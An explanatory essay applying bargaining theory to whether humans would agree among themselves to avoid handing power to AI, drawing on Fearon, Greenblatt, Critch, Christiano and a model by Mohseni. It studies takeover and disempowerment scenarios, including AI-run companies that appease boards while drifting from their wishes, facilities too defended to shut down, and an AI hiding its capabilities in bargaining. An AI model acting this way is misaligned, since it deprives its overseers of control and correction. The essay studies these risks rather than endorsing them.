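# Would humans bargain away costly transfers of power to AI?

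## How bargaining theory explains costly conflict

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and political science, studies how parties with partly opposed interests divide something they all want, and why they sometimes fail to agree. Researchers have applied it to wages, lawsuits and wars. These failures look wasteful. Two sides that fight a war over land, for example, could have agreed beforehand on the division they end up with and kept what the fighting destroyed.

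The theory bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Competition gives companies and states a reason to hand more work and decisions to AI systems. Some writers expect this to end with humans losing power to AI. Others reply that people who would all lose from such a handover have good reason to make a deal to prevent it. Power here means control over the long-run use of resources. A program that schedules deliveries for a shipping company has no power in this sense, because it carries out the company's decisions. Power is transferred to AI when AI systems come to direct resources to ends that no human or human group can revise.

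*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in detail that humans could lose power to AI even if no AI system plots a takeover and each one does what its owner asks. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they depend on human work and thought. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes and recruits its police from among them, for example, can neglect them only so far. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens, and firms or governments that insist on keeping humans in charge lose ground to rivals that do not. People might stay rich for a time while their share of influence shrinks, or they might end up unable to afford land and energy. The paper argues that they would not necessarily notice and coordinate to stop this, because the companies that profit from the change can spend their growing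 wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. Its case rests mostly on mechanisms and historical analogies, such as oil states whose rulers need little tax revenue and answer less to their citizens. Bargaining theory offers a simple model as a starting point for working out whether coordination would in fact fail.

### Two parties and a prize

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a territory or a market. They can agree on a split, with x for A and 1 − x for B, or they can fight. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting costs A c_A and costs B c_B. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) set out the problem of war in this form, and later work adopted it.

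For A, fighting is a gamble with an average payoff of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A, which comes to p − c_A. If A is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average, it prefers any share larger than that to a fight. B's average payoff from fighting is 1 − p − c_B. B therefore prefers a split whenever 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as saying that x is smaller than p + c_B. Both parties prefer agreement to conflict when

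p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

The values of x that satisfy this make up the bargaining range. Its width is (p + c_B) − (p − c_A) = c_A + c_B, the total cost of the conflict. Because p cancels out, relative strength affects where the range lies but not how wide it is, at least as long as both ends fall between 0 and 1.

If p = 0.5 and fighting costs each side 0.1, fighting is worth 0.4 to each side. A therefore accepts anything above 0.4, and B accepts anything that leaves A with less than 0.6. The range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and its width of 0.2 equals their combined cost of fighting. If A were stronger, with p = 0.8, the range would move to between 0.7 and 0.9 and keep its width. With p back at 0.5 and a cost of only 0.01 each, the range would shrink to between 0.49 and 0.51, but it would still exist. A split in proportion to strength, with x equal to p, always lies inside the range.

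In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 if they agree on how, or they can fight, with each paying $20 for an even chance at all of it. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both do better with any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31. People who dislike risk will accept a wider range of splits, because they value a sure $50 more than an even chance at $100. They would both prefer some splits to fighting even if it were free.

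The costs are measured relative to the value of the prize, so c_A is large if A would suffer heavy damage, or if it would suffer modest damage fighting over something it hardly wants. For example, a small border skirmish over a rock of little value can have a high c_A.

The model does not determine where in the range the parties settle. That depends on how they bargain, and the settlement can be very lopsided even when it is better than war for both sides. Without a deal, each side gets 0.4 (these payoffs are their disagreement point), and a deal gives them another 0.2 to divide. If B can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer A about 0.4, just enough to make fighting pointless, and keep roughly 0.6. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyzes this case and finds that the side making the offer keeps everything that peace saves.

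Lawsuits have the same structure. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, describes an accident victim who would certainly win $100,000 at trial. The trial would cost the victim $60,000 and the injurer $65,000. It would therefore leave the victim with $40,000 and the injurer down $165,000, so both would prefer any settlement between those amounts. If they settle for $90,000, the victim is better off by $50,000 and the injurer by $75,000, which together equal the $125,000 in trial costs they avoid.

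### The puzzle, and Fearon's three answers

If a range of better deals always exists, why does anyone fight? Powell calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war. Expecting to gain more than it loses doesn't explain why a side fights, because it could gain even more from a deal. In the worked example, a fight is worth 0.4 to each side, but an even split would give each 0.5. Fearon makes the same complaint about the claim that wars happen because no world government exists to prevent them. The absence of a government explains why states *can* fight, but not why they pass up a bargain that both would prefer.

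Most disputes end as the model suggests. According to figures that Shavell collects, about 90 percent of state court cases and more than 99 percent of federal court cases in the United States end without a trial. These figures somewhat overstate the settlement rate, because plaintiffs drop some cases and judges dismiss others, but they also omit disputes that people settle before filing. Still, some disputes end in trial or war, and Fearon allows three explanations that are consistent with both sides being rational.

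One cause of costly conflict is private information. One side knows something about its own strength, costs or aims that the other does not, and has reason to misstate it. For example, a job candidate tells an employer that another firm has offered more. This may be true, but the employer knows that candidates say it either way, so it declines to match the offer and loses someone it would gladly have paid. States also misstate their strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's theory to rivalry over AI, mentions a story that the Soviet Union flew the same aircraft over a parade more than once so that foreign observers would count too many.

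Another reason bargaining fails is a commitment problem, where one party will later have both the power and the incentive to break the deal. Suppose a homeowner wants a new roof and a builder wants the job, but the builder asks for the full price in advance. He could then walk away with the money, so the homeowner refuses and the roof isn't replaced. Courts usually solve this problem by enforcing contracts. There is no such court between states, so a government that would give up territory for a ceasefire has to consider what will stop its neighbour from trying to take more in a few years.

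The remaining explanation for costly conflict is an indivisible stake, which loses most of its value when the parties share it. For example, two sisters may both want their grandmother's violin, which is useless if they split it. Fearon's example is which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. He finds this explanation weaker than the other two because one side can take the prize and pay the other for it, or they can toss a coin.

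Private information can keep the parties from finding a deal in the bargaining range, while a commitment problem can stop them from relying on one they have found. Anyone who predicts that humans will bargain to avoid a costly handover to AI is therefore predicting that the parties will find a better deal and be able to rely on it, which is a stronger claim than that such a deal exists.

### What the model takes for granted

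The model produces a bargaining range easily because it makes many assumptions. Each party is a single decision-maker that knows its own interests, bears its own costs, and can divide the prize as finely as it likes. Fearon also assumes that the parties understand there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates differ, and that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) list similar simplifications for their basic model and note that researchers have since relaxed all of them.

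The assumption that each party bears its own costs matters a great deal for war, because a president may enjoy the glory of a victory while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses. If c_A counts only what the president personally suffers, it may be close to zero, which would make the bargaining range much narrower than if c_A counted the whole country's costs. Fearon regards such cases as very important in practice but sets them aside to find out what could make even a unified and rational state fight.

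The arithmetic also rests on the assumption that there are only two parties. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 contains the deals that A and B both prefer to fighting, but it doesn't show how those deals affect anyone else. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, observes that a plaintiff deciding whether to sue considers her own costs but ignores those of the defendant and of the state, which supplies the judge and the courtroom. An injurer who expects to settle for $90,000 also has less reason to be careful than one who expects a trial to cost him $165,000, and the people he might injure next have no part in the negotiation. A third party, meaning anyone outside a dispute who is affected by it, can gain or lose from either a fight or a settlement.

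"Conflict" here includes any contest, not just war, that uses up something of value and that a possible agreement would avoid. Two firms racing to release a product fit this description if each spends heavily, or skimps on testing, for a chance at a market they could have shared. Competition law may forbid the sharing, which is itself an obstacle to bargaining. Sabotage also counts as conflict. The LessWrong post considers a country that attacks a rival to keep it from being first to build superintelligent AI, which would be a costly way of settling who controls the technology.

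Arms races fit the basic model a little less neatly, because it counts only the costs of fighting, and the parties also buy weapons in peacetime. Powell shows that a state may prefer war to an armed peace if deterring an enemy forever costs more than trying to eliminate the threat once. An agreement that prevents war but leaves both sides heavily armed saves none of the cost of the arms race. To save that as well, the two sides would have to agree about weapons too.

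### Who gets what the parties lose

So far, this section has counted the costs c_A and c_B as losses to the parties without considering where they go. In Shavell's example of a lawsuit, the injurer pays the victim a $100,000 award. This is a transfer, because the victim gains what the injurer loses. The two litigants also spend a total of $125,000 on the trial, which neither of them receives. Overall, the injurer loses $165,000 and the victim gains $40,000, so the trial is negative-sum for the two of them.

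But suppose the whole $125,000 is lawyers' fees. Then the money the litigants lose is income to the lawyers, and anyone who looks only at the litigants will miss where it went.

The trial still costs society as a whole. The lawyers spent months on it that they could have spent on other work, and nobody receives what that work would have produced. Economists call this lost value a deadweight loss. If a lawyer charges $60,000 for time that would have earned her $50,000 elsewhere, the trial leaves her $10,000 better off, and the other $50,000 roughly measures the value of the work she didn't do. In the United States as a whole, by Shavell's figures, legal services took up about 1 percent of the labour force and 1.3 percent of output around 2000.

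Wars also cause both kinds of loss. When a shell destroys a bridge, everyone loses the bridge, but the shell's manufacturer keeps the profit from selling the shell. The bridge fits the common claim, made in the LessWrong post, that war causes large deadweight losses to the states that fight it, but some of what those states lose goes to others.

The same care is necessary when the parties are human rivals and the bystanders are AI systems. In the worked example, A and B lose 0.2 of the prize by fighting, but the model does not specify whether that 0.2 is destroyed, goes to other people, or comes under the control of AI. Someone who holds that competition among humans merely wastes resources is claiming that the 0.2 is destroyed, and we cannot determine from the bargaining range whether that is true.

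## The argument that competition wastes power without passing it to AI

A critic listed corruption, coercion, inequality and coordination failures as signs of a badly run world. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt did not dispute the list, but asked how any of these would move power from humans to something else. He thinks they often leave the people involved worse off in total, but mostly shift power inefficiently from some humans to others. If he is right, AI gains control of none of the 0.2 that A and B lose by fighting.

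### The argument in four steps

Greenblatt and others have made this argument in comments and replies, not as a formal proof. It concerns a world in which people know how to build aligned AI, meaning here AI that does what its own user or owner wants. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A transfer of power to AI would leave the humans who control resources now worse off by their own standards.
2. These people can see the danger coming, because they can ask AI systems that serve them where a decision will lead.
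3. They can avoid it, either by each keeping control of what they own or by agreeing with their rivals not to give control away.
4. Where they fail to agree, they waste resources or lose them to other humans, and AI systems do not end up in control.

The first two steps require only self-interest, because a shareholder can prefer wealth to powerlessness, or ask an AI for advice, without anyone else's agreement. The third step can happen in two ways. Greenblatt relies on each owner keeping control of their own property, and says explicitly that his argument isn't about coordination. He expects shareholders and board members to vote against anything that would strip them of power. He doesn't mind if they let AI make all the business decisions, because what matters to him is "who ultimately gets to spend the profits".

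Agreeing with rivals requires coordination, which people need when one person's restraint achieves little. For example, a country that disarms alone does not end an arms race. The last step of the argument can't depend on coordination, because it describes what happens after coordination has failed. It depends on the owners' self-interest and on their AI systems still serving them while they compete.

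The step about advice drew the most doubt. Greenblatt expects people to ask AI systems what would follow from a proposed way of running an organisation, and to choose another way if the answer is that all humans would lose power. But leaders often serve the institutions they nominally run, and people also ignore good advice. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, points out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists, who would have told him that price controls would harm Venezuela. Byrnes sees no reason to think an AI adviser would have fared better.

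If each owner only has to protect their own property, those who ignore good advice lose influence to those who follow it, and humans as a whole keep most of what they had. A treaty, by contrast, can fail when only some people follow good advice. Byrnes imagines a race among governments to cut back their oversight of AI, in which half of the decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate an end to the race and the other half think the idea is stupid. The race then continues despite the first half's good judgment.

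### The production web

In 2021 Andrew Critch, who studies the risks of many AI systems interacting, described how humans could lose control without any single AI seizing it. In his story, companies hand their management to AI software. The more fully automated companies close deals faster and negotiate more inventively, so they outcompete the others. Firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities start trading with one another and with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a network Critch calls a production web, which can run without input from any company outside it.

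Board members can no longer tell whether these companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone is sure something has gone wrong, the facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs to shut down. The companies then gradually use up or spoil farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which their machines can do without, until humans cannot survive.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked Critch which decision by an aligned firm would bring this about. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate, join the same network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could. It would differ from other firms only in holding the proceeds for its shareholders. He also asked why the AI managing the firm wouldn't warn the board if it saw a disaster approaching. And he argued that AI systems that served people should put as much effort into securing food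 and oxygen, if these ran short, as other systems put into building factories.

Christiano considered two answers that Critch might give. The first was that the aligned systems might have handed their work to unaligned successors, but that would be an ordinary failure of alignment. The second was that competition might force every firm to reinvest all it earned, leaving nothing for people. Christiano argued that the cost of avoiding this is tiny, even over cosmological time, because an owner who is willing to wait can let a firm reinvest nearly everything now and decide later what to do with the wealth. Until then, the firm need only set aside enough to keep people alive. In a later discussion, Greenblatt put the present cost of feeding everyone at about 1 percent of world output, a share that would fall if AI made the economy much larger. Another participant objected that keeping people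 as comfortable as they are today would take closer to 100 percent of today's output, though this too would become a smaller share of output as the economy grew.

The same participant compared two firms that each spend $10,000 a month. One pays a human $5,000 and spends the rest on five AI workers, while the other spends it all on ten AI workers. Investors will prefer the second firm, and the first may go bankrupt. This is a strong argument that people will lose their jobs, and Greenblatt accepts that this could happen quickly. But the second firm's investors are still human. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that when human labour loses its value, a small fraction of humans will by default still own capital and live well on what it earns. This would be bad for people who own no capital, but the power they lose would go to other humans.

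In his answer to Christiano, Critch suggested that an automated chief executive would at first meet its board regularly to check that it was still doing what the board wanted. These meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the AI to act without them, even if the AI warned that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but in his scenario they never agree to do so, and antitrust law may prevent it. Critch calls this a bargaining failure. He concluded that an additional researcher could do more good by working on how AI-run companies and countries will bargain than on alignment, which large companies already have commercial reasons to pursue.

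Christiano replied that such an executive is misaligned. In his view, alignment research exists to prevent exactly this kind of AI, one that keeps the board content while drifting from what the board really wants, or that takes people's property and won't give it back on request. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and would call the AI imperfectly aligned.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as giving up power, but Christiano's question remains under either definition. A board that cancels its meetings gives up decisions, but it gives up power only if it cannot take those decisions back. In Critch's story, the boards lose that ability at some point after they cancel their meetings and before they find the factories too well defended to close. He attributes this to many small concessions, which the boards approved while wishing their rivals would stop making them. These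 concessions explain why the boards would know less and less about their companies, but not why an AI that still followed their instructions would refuse an order to stop.

Other participants argued that the boards, or their governments, would make a deal. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, suggested that people with aligned AI could leave the problem of cooperation to the AI. Even uncooperative systems would have reason to redesign themselves to cooperate if they saw a small chance that their rivals would do the same. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run effects of AI, pointed out that few parties would have to agree. By his figures, world output in 2021 was more than $130 trillion, of which the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers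 regulate companies and invade small countries for far less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, the advisers would tell them that unregulated competition could kill the leaders too.

Shulman acknowledged that his reasoning could fail if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them. He also granted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Another participant proposed a case in which leaders take such a risk unknowingly. They give military decisions to AI systems that serve them faithfully but bargain badly, and the systems' automatic threats start a war too fast for humans to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to such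 incompetent systems, and he expected any AI powerful enough for the job to forecast the danger reasonably well.

Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance this century of a race in which two or more cultures keep loosening their control over technology until humans die out. He put the chance of a single AI system or group taking over the world at no more than about 3 percent. These are personal estimates, and neither he nor Shulman offered evidence that could settle their disagreement about governments.

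### A race between two companies

The argument resumed in 2025, in the comments under the post that announced the gradual disempowerment paper. The critic who gave Greenblatt the list of the world's failures, apparently David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, thought that competition would defeat even people who wanted to keep control. He argued that AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, so an organisation that waits hours or weeks for humans to decide will lose to one that doesn't. In his simple model, two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The humans in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in team B ask for the same thing, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. He predicted that team A would survive and that its humans would no longer be in power.

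Greenblatt thought this was a reasonable start but changed several parts of it. He asked why only one team could survive, and why B should insist on certainty when it could try to keep as much power as possible on average. In his version, A and B are AI companies. A only wants AI systems descended from its own to have power, while B wants its own humans to control as many resources as possible. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, so it wins half of the time if neither company delays.

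If alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does, while using a tiny fraction of resources to keep B's humans alive and letting them decide how resources are used in the long run. Greenblatt concludes that B still has almost a 50 percent chance of winning, even if the winner takes everything.

If alignment is not solved, B has to spend time on it. Greenblatt supposes that B delays for a month to work on safety and that this gives it a 50 percent chance of ending up with AI it can trust. B now wins the race only if it began more than one month ahead, which happens in 2 of the 6 months in the range, or 1/3 of the time. Its chance of winning and staying in control is therefore

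1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6,

compared with 1/2 before. In the other 5/6 of cases AI systems hold the power. A's systems win 2/3 of the time, as A wanted, and in the remaining 1/6 B wins the race with an AI that it cannot control.

That is a large loss of power to AI, but Greenblatt denies that it supports the gradual disempowerment paper. B loses because it failed to align its AI and because A's people did not care about keeping control. If they did care, he says, the companies could in principle coordinate, although that might not work.

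Extending his numbers slightly shows when they would have to. Suppose that both companies want to stay in control, each cares only about its own success, and a company that skips the month of safety work still has a 40 percent chance of controlling its AI. The table gives each company's chance of both winning the race and staying in control.

| | B delays | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | A 25%, B 25% | A 17%, B 27% |
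| A races | A 27%, B 17% | A 20%, B 20% |

A and B each improve their own chance of staying in control by racing, whatever the other does. Without an agreement, both race and each has a 20 percent chance, compared with 25 percent if both had delayed. The chance that neither stays in control rises from 50 to 60 percent. AI systems that neither company controls gain the ten percentage points that the companies lose.

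If skipping the safety work left only a 30 percent chance of control, each company would delay even without an agreement, because racing would reduce its own chances. Companies need to coordinate only when skipping the work is dangerous but still worth the risk to each of them. This argument assumes that alignment is uncertain, so it does not refute Greenblatt, who accepts that racing could hand power to misaligned AI. But anyone who expects failed bargains only to waste resources is assuming that alignment will be solved before the competition becomes intense.

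Greenblatt and Krueger also disagree about how long companies would face an alignment tax, the extra time or lost performance needed to keep AI under human control. Greenblatt thinks a company can bear it just once, because a sufficiently aligned AI will help its owners align the next one. Krueger expects the tax to continue, because checking that an AI is safe would take a lot of time and resources even if the AI were safe, and companies that didn't check would move faster. He imagines an AI that offers to build a successor which will let its owners win but has only a 90 percent chance of being aligned, and he expects people to accept. Bearing the tax once would leave a company with a smaller share, but bearing it in every round could eventually leave it with almost nothing.

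Greenblatt says his argument isn't airtight. He concedes that even if alignment is solved, there could in principle be an equilibrium in which everyone seeks power but ends up with almost nothing, because the harm they do to one another lets something non-human take over. However, he doesn't see a plausible way for this to happen. He also doesn't expect the transition to go well for most people, and thinks it quite plausible that conflict, whether among humans or with misaligned AI, will kill more than half of them. But he thinks even a war with biological weapons would be unlikely to leave humans with no power, unless misaligned AI took advantage of it.

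### Can aligned AI copy any strategy?

Greenblatt's claim that B's AI can seek power just as A's does rests on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it, as with money or land.

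An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips will buy land, build power stations and find allies, because these will help it make paperclips later. An AI that serves a family can do the same things, and will act differently only at the end, when it asks the family what they want instead of making paperclips. So if humans and their AI systems begin with 99 percent of the world's resources, they should end with about 99 percent. This requires no treaty, which is why the idea matters so much to the claim that self-interest is enough.

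Christiano assumed this for the sake of argument and listed ways it might fail. One is that people want things besides influence over the distant future. In his example, unaligned AI starts with 1 percent of resources and uses all of it to gain influence, while humans start with 99 percent and use only a tenth of their share that way. The AI is then using 1 percent of total resources to gain influence against the humans' 9.9 percent, and it ends up with roughly 10 percent of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for the AI, which the human majority might even take back, for example by taxing savers.

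Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, was less reassured. He thought that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. He also saw a conflict between obeying people and competing well on their behalf. An AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't, and an unaligned rival can exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that the relevant instruction is to gain flexible influence and keep it under the user's control, rather than to start a particular kind of company. An AI with that instruction can use plans its user would never have thought of. But he shared part of Dai's worry, and was particularly concerned that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

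David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and another author of the gradual disempowerment paper, raises a different worry. He compares people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human representatives, but the city's economy runs on deals between humans, many of whom care only about their own growth and security. The representatives cannot always make wealth as freely as the others, so they become a small and weak constituency. Buyers and tax collectors keep driving up the cost of the forest, until even monkeys with shares in the city's companies have to sell their land and then run out of money for rent. Duvenaud offers this as a loose analogy. It would fail if the monkeys' representatives could invest as well as anyone else, which is the assumption behind strategy-stealing.

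In a July 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that people often confuse. The first is negative-sum contests, such as arms races, which waste resources. Because everyone involved would welcome a way out, Carlsmith is optimistic that coordination can prevent many of these contests, especially as technology improves. The second is that strategy-stealing can fail even without such waste, because some values may be better suited to competition than others.

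His main example is a civilisation he compares to locusts, which aims only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. An AI that wanted paperclips would find this absurd, since it could have made paperclips from the galaxy, and it would readily agree with humans that neither side should do it. The locusts would refuse because they want to burn things. In the basic model, a party that enjoys the destruction has a negative cost of conflict, and if it gains as much from the conflict as the other side loses, no bargaining range is left.

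Carlsmith also mentions more ordinary disadvantages. People with good values may refuse to lie or steal. They have fragile human bodies to protect, and they may spend time reflecting while a less thoughtful rival goes ahead. They may also be unwilling to use a winning strategy that involves a great deal of suffering. He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "may well be false in important ways", though he does not try to estimate the size of these handicaps.

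The usual answer is to stop beings like the locusts from existing or gaining power. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require some of this, but he finds the necessary control frightening because whoever held it could become a tyrant or stop the world from changing at all. Prevention would also make human agreement necessary again, because humans cannot bargain with the locusts themselves. They can still agree with one another never to build them, as long as they do so while they have the power to enforce the deal.

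### What each side has to show

Those who expect self-interest to protect human control need to show that keeping control takes little sacrifice, or at least that people have to make the sacrifice only once. They also need to show that owners who have let AI run their affairs for years could still change its instructions and be obeyed. Where each person's restraint is not enough, they need reasons to think that rivals will reach an agreement. Duvenaud grants that an AI truly aligned with one person would try to help that person out of such traps, but he is unsure whether collective problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. If several states in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might end the race, or they might try to outdo one another with threats they could not withdraw.

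The other side needs a sequence of events in which AI systems do what their owners want and the owners want to keep control, yet nobody has control at the end. One commenter on the gradual disempowerment paper asked for such a story, which could be simple or even exaggerated as long as every step was plausible. It would have to end with AI systems using resources for purposes that no human endorses, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians in charge.

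That commenter had named three conditions under which humans should keep control: people can prevent their AI systems from seriously lying to them, no powerful society gives AI strong property rights before it is confident that AI is aligned, and no world war breaks out that could destroy humanity. One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of these conditions failing completely, but he expected the limits on AI rights to matter most and to fail first. If AI systems could own property outright, a human firm that lost to them in fair competition would lose its resources to AI, even if its own AI had served it faithfully.

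## Peaceful agreements that still move power to AI

An AI system that can own property can also bargain on its own behalf. The basic model then applies to humans and AI as it does to any two parties, as long as the AI acts as if it had its own aims rather than simply doing what an owner wants. A settlement saves what a fight would have destroyed, but humans may still lose control under it.

Suppose humans and an AI both want control of resources worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If the AI would win with probability 0.3, both sides prefer peace as long as the AI's share is between 0.2 and 0.4. If the AI improves until it would win with probability 0.8, the range becomes 0.7 to 0.9. If they settle in the middle of the range each time, the AI's share rises without a fight from 0.3 to 0.8, and the humans' share falls from 0.7 to 0.2.

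A fight at either stage would be negative-sum, because it would leave humans and AI with 0.8 to share instead of 1. The move from the old settlement to the new one destroys nothing, and the AI gains exactly the 0.5 that humans lose. Economists distinguish efficiency (whether the parties waste anything) from distribution (who gets what). The claim that people bargain their way out of negative-sum outcomes is about efficiency, so it can be true at every moment even as most of the world's resources pass to AI.

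Power has moved to the AI only if humans can't later redirect what it holds. Humans would prefer to stop the AI at 0.3, but that would require an agreement about future strength, which is harder to keep than an agreement about present shares.

### Better off than what?

A fifth of a much richer world might still be worth more to humans than the whole of a poorer one. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, examines when this would be true. Its model compares how well off humans were before AI existed (the pre-AI baseline) with what they would get if bargaining with the AI failed (the disagreement point). Bargaining guarantees humans only the disagreement point, which could be lower than the baseline. A shopkeeper who pays a gang to leave his windows alone does better than if he refused, and so does the gang, but he was better off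 before the gang arrived.

In the model, humans and the AI split one unit of resources, with humans getting a share x and the AI getting 1 − x. The AI turns each unit into κ units of whatever it wants, so κ measures its capability. If humans get less than x̄, the share that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going, the AI works at only a fraction θ of that rate. θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it produces nothing without humans to 1 if it doesn't need them.

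AI also makes resources more productive in human hands, by a factor s. With a share x of the resources, humans get a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx). Before AI, s was 1 and humans had everything, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They are as well off as before when sx = 1, so the share they need is x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources four times as productive for humans, they need a quarter of the resources.

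Consider an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. Without them it can use all the resources, but only at the reduced rate, so it produces κθ. If it leaves humans a share x of at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from the deal only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ.

An AI that gave humans less than x̄ would give up resources and get nothing in return. Humans do better than before only if x is larger than x_h. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists only if x_h and x̄ are both smaller than 1 − θ, or

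θ < 1 − max(x_h, x̄).

Capability cancels out, so an AI a thousand times as capable will give humans the same share as long as it depends on them to the same degree.

If x_h is 0.25 and x̄ is 0.05, exchange alone can keep humans above their baseline only while θ is below 0.75. At θ = 0.5, any human share between 0.25 and 0.5 benefits both sides. At θ = 0.8, the AI will give humans a share of at most 0.2, which leaves them with a payoff of about 0.55, down from 0.63.

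Even when exchange works, it can leave humans better off than before but without most of their power. If the parties settle on a human share of 0.3 at θ = 0.5, the human payoff rises to about 0.70, but the AI now uses 70 percent of the resources for its own ends, whereas humans used to direct all of them. The baseline doesn't capture this loss because it measures how much humans get out of resources, not who controls the rest.

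Humans have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI. Let γ be the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce. The AI's fallback is then κ(θ − γ) instead of κθ, and it will leave humans up to 1 − θ + γ. With θ = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, humans can get up to 0.3, which is enough. Once the AI needs nothing from humans, γ alone has to exceed x_h, so humans would need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what the AI could produce. Mohseni doesn't call this mutualism, because the AI would do better if humans weren't there. The threat also shrinks as the AI becomes more capable. If humans can do a fixed amount of damage, a tenfold increase in the AI's capability cuts γ to a tenth of its old value.

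The model doesn't show that AI will become independent. Mohseni assumes that θ rises with capability, but accepts that it might stay low if new kinds of human work keep appearing. Humans might also misjudge θ, since a capable AI can have reasons to hide what it can do.

### Needing humans without paying them well

A deal that benefits both sides exists when the condition on θ holds, but humans still have to secure it. Mohseni predicts the outcome with a version of John Nash's bargaining solution, in which the parties choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains over their disagreement points, with each gain weighted by bargaining power. As the AI's weight approaches 1, the AI takes nearly all of the gain, as if it could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

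Suppose the AI produces nothing without humans (θ = 0), and humans would lose half of their pre-AI payoff if talks failed, leaving them with about 0.32. With resources four times as productive as before, a share of 0.095 gives humans the same payoff, and it exceeds the 0.05 needed to keep them working. An AI with strong bargaining power therefore offers barely more than 0.095. Humans accept because refusing would leave them no better off, and the AI keeps about 90 percent of the resources. Humans end up half as well off as before AI, even though the AI would produce nothing without them.

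The AI's dependence on humans limits what they could get, but what they do get also depends on how much a breakdown in bargaining would hurt them. If they could refuse without being harmed, they would keep at least their baseline. Competition among AI systems for human partners would also raise the human share, but never beyond 1 − θ, where the winning system gains nothing. These results assume that humanity bargains as a single party. Separate groups that can replace one another would undercut each other and do worse.

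Mohseni also ran the model on 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A mutually beneficial share existed in 62 percent of them, but an uncaring AI agreed to one in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the parameter ranges chosen and are not probabilities. In another illustration, the AI's independence and bargaining power grow together. Humans fall below their baseline once the AI can produce about a third of its full output alone, even though a mutually beneficial deal exists until it can produce two thirds.

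### How much the AI has to care

So far the AI has cared only about its own output. Mohseni also considers an AI that puts weight α on the human payoff and 1 − α on its own output, and calls α the AI's alignment. Alignment here means caring about humans in general, whereas in Greenblatt's argument it meant obeying an owner.

Suppose humans have no leverage left and the AI has all the bargaining power. It will leave them more than x_h only if, at that share, a little more for humans is worth more to it than what it gives up. With s = 4, an extra unit of resources at x_h is worth about 1.47 to humans at the margin, and it would give the AI κ. The AI therefore goes past x_h only if 1.47α is larger than κ(1 − α), which means

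α > κ/(κ + 1.47).

The AI needs a weight of just over 0.4 at κ = 1, about 0.87 at κ = 10, and more than 0.998 at κ = 1,000.

Partial alignment can therefore work at first and stop working later. An AI with κ = 1 that weighs its own output and the human payoff equally leaves humans about 35 percent of the resources, and their payoff rises to 0.75. If its capability grows to 100 and its values stay the same, it prefers to leave them nothing, because even the first bit of resources, which humans value most, is worth 4 per unit to them and 100 per unit to the AI. Humans then get only what they would have had without an agreement.

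These numbers depend on the units we use to measure the two payoffs, so 0.87 means nothing by itself. The upward trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, the value of another unit of resources to the AI keeps growing relative to its value to humans. If the AI's goals are easier to satisfy, the required weight stops rising. The median required weight was 0.98 with this premise and 0.51 without it, among the parameter combinations in which the AI was most independent, had the most bargaining power and could hurt humans the most. In either case the AI would have to stay aligned, which may be difficult if variants that keep more for themselves spread faster.

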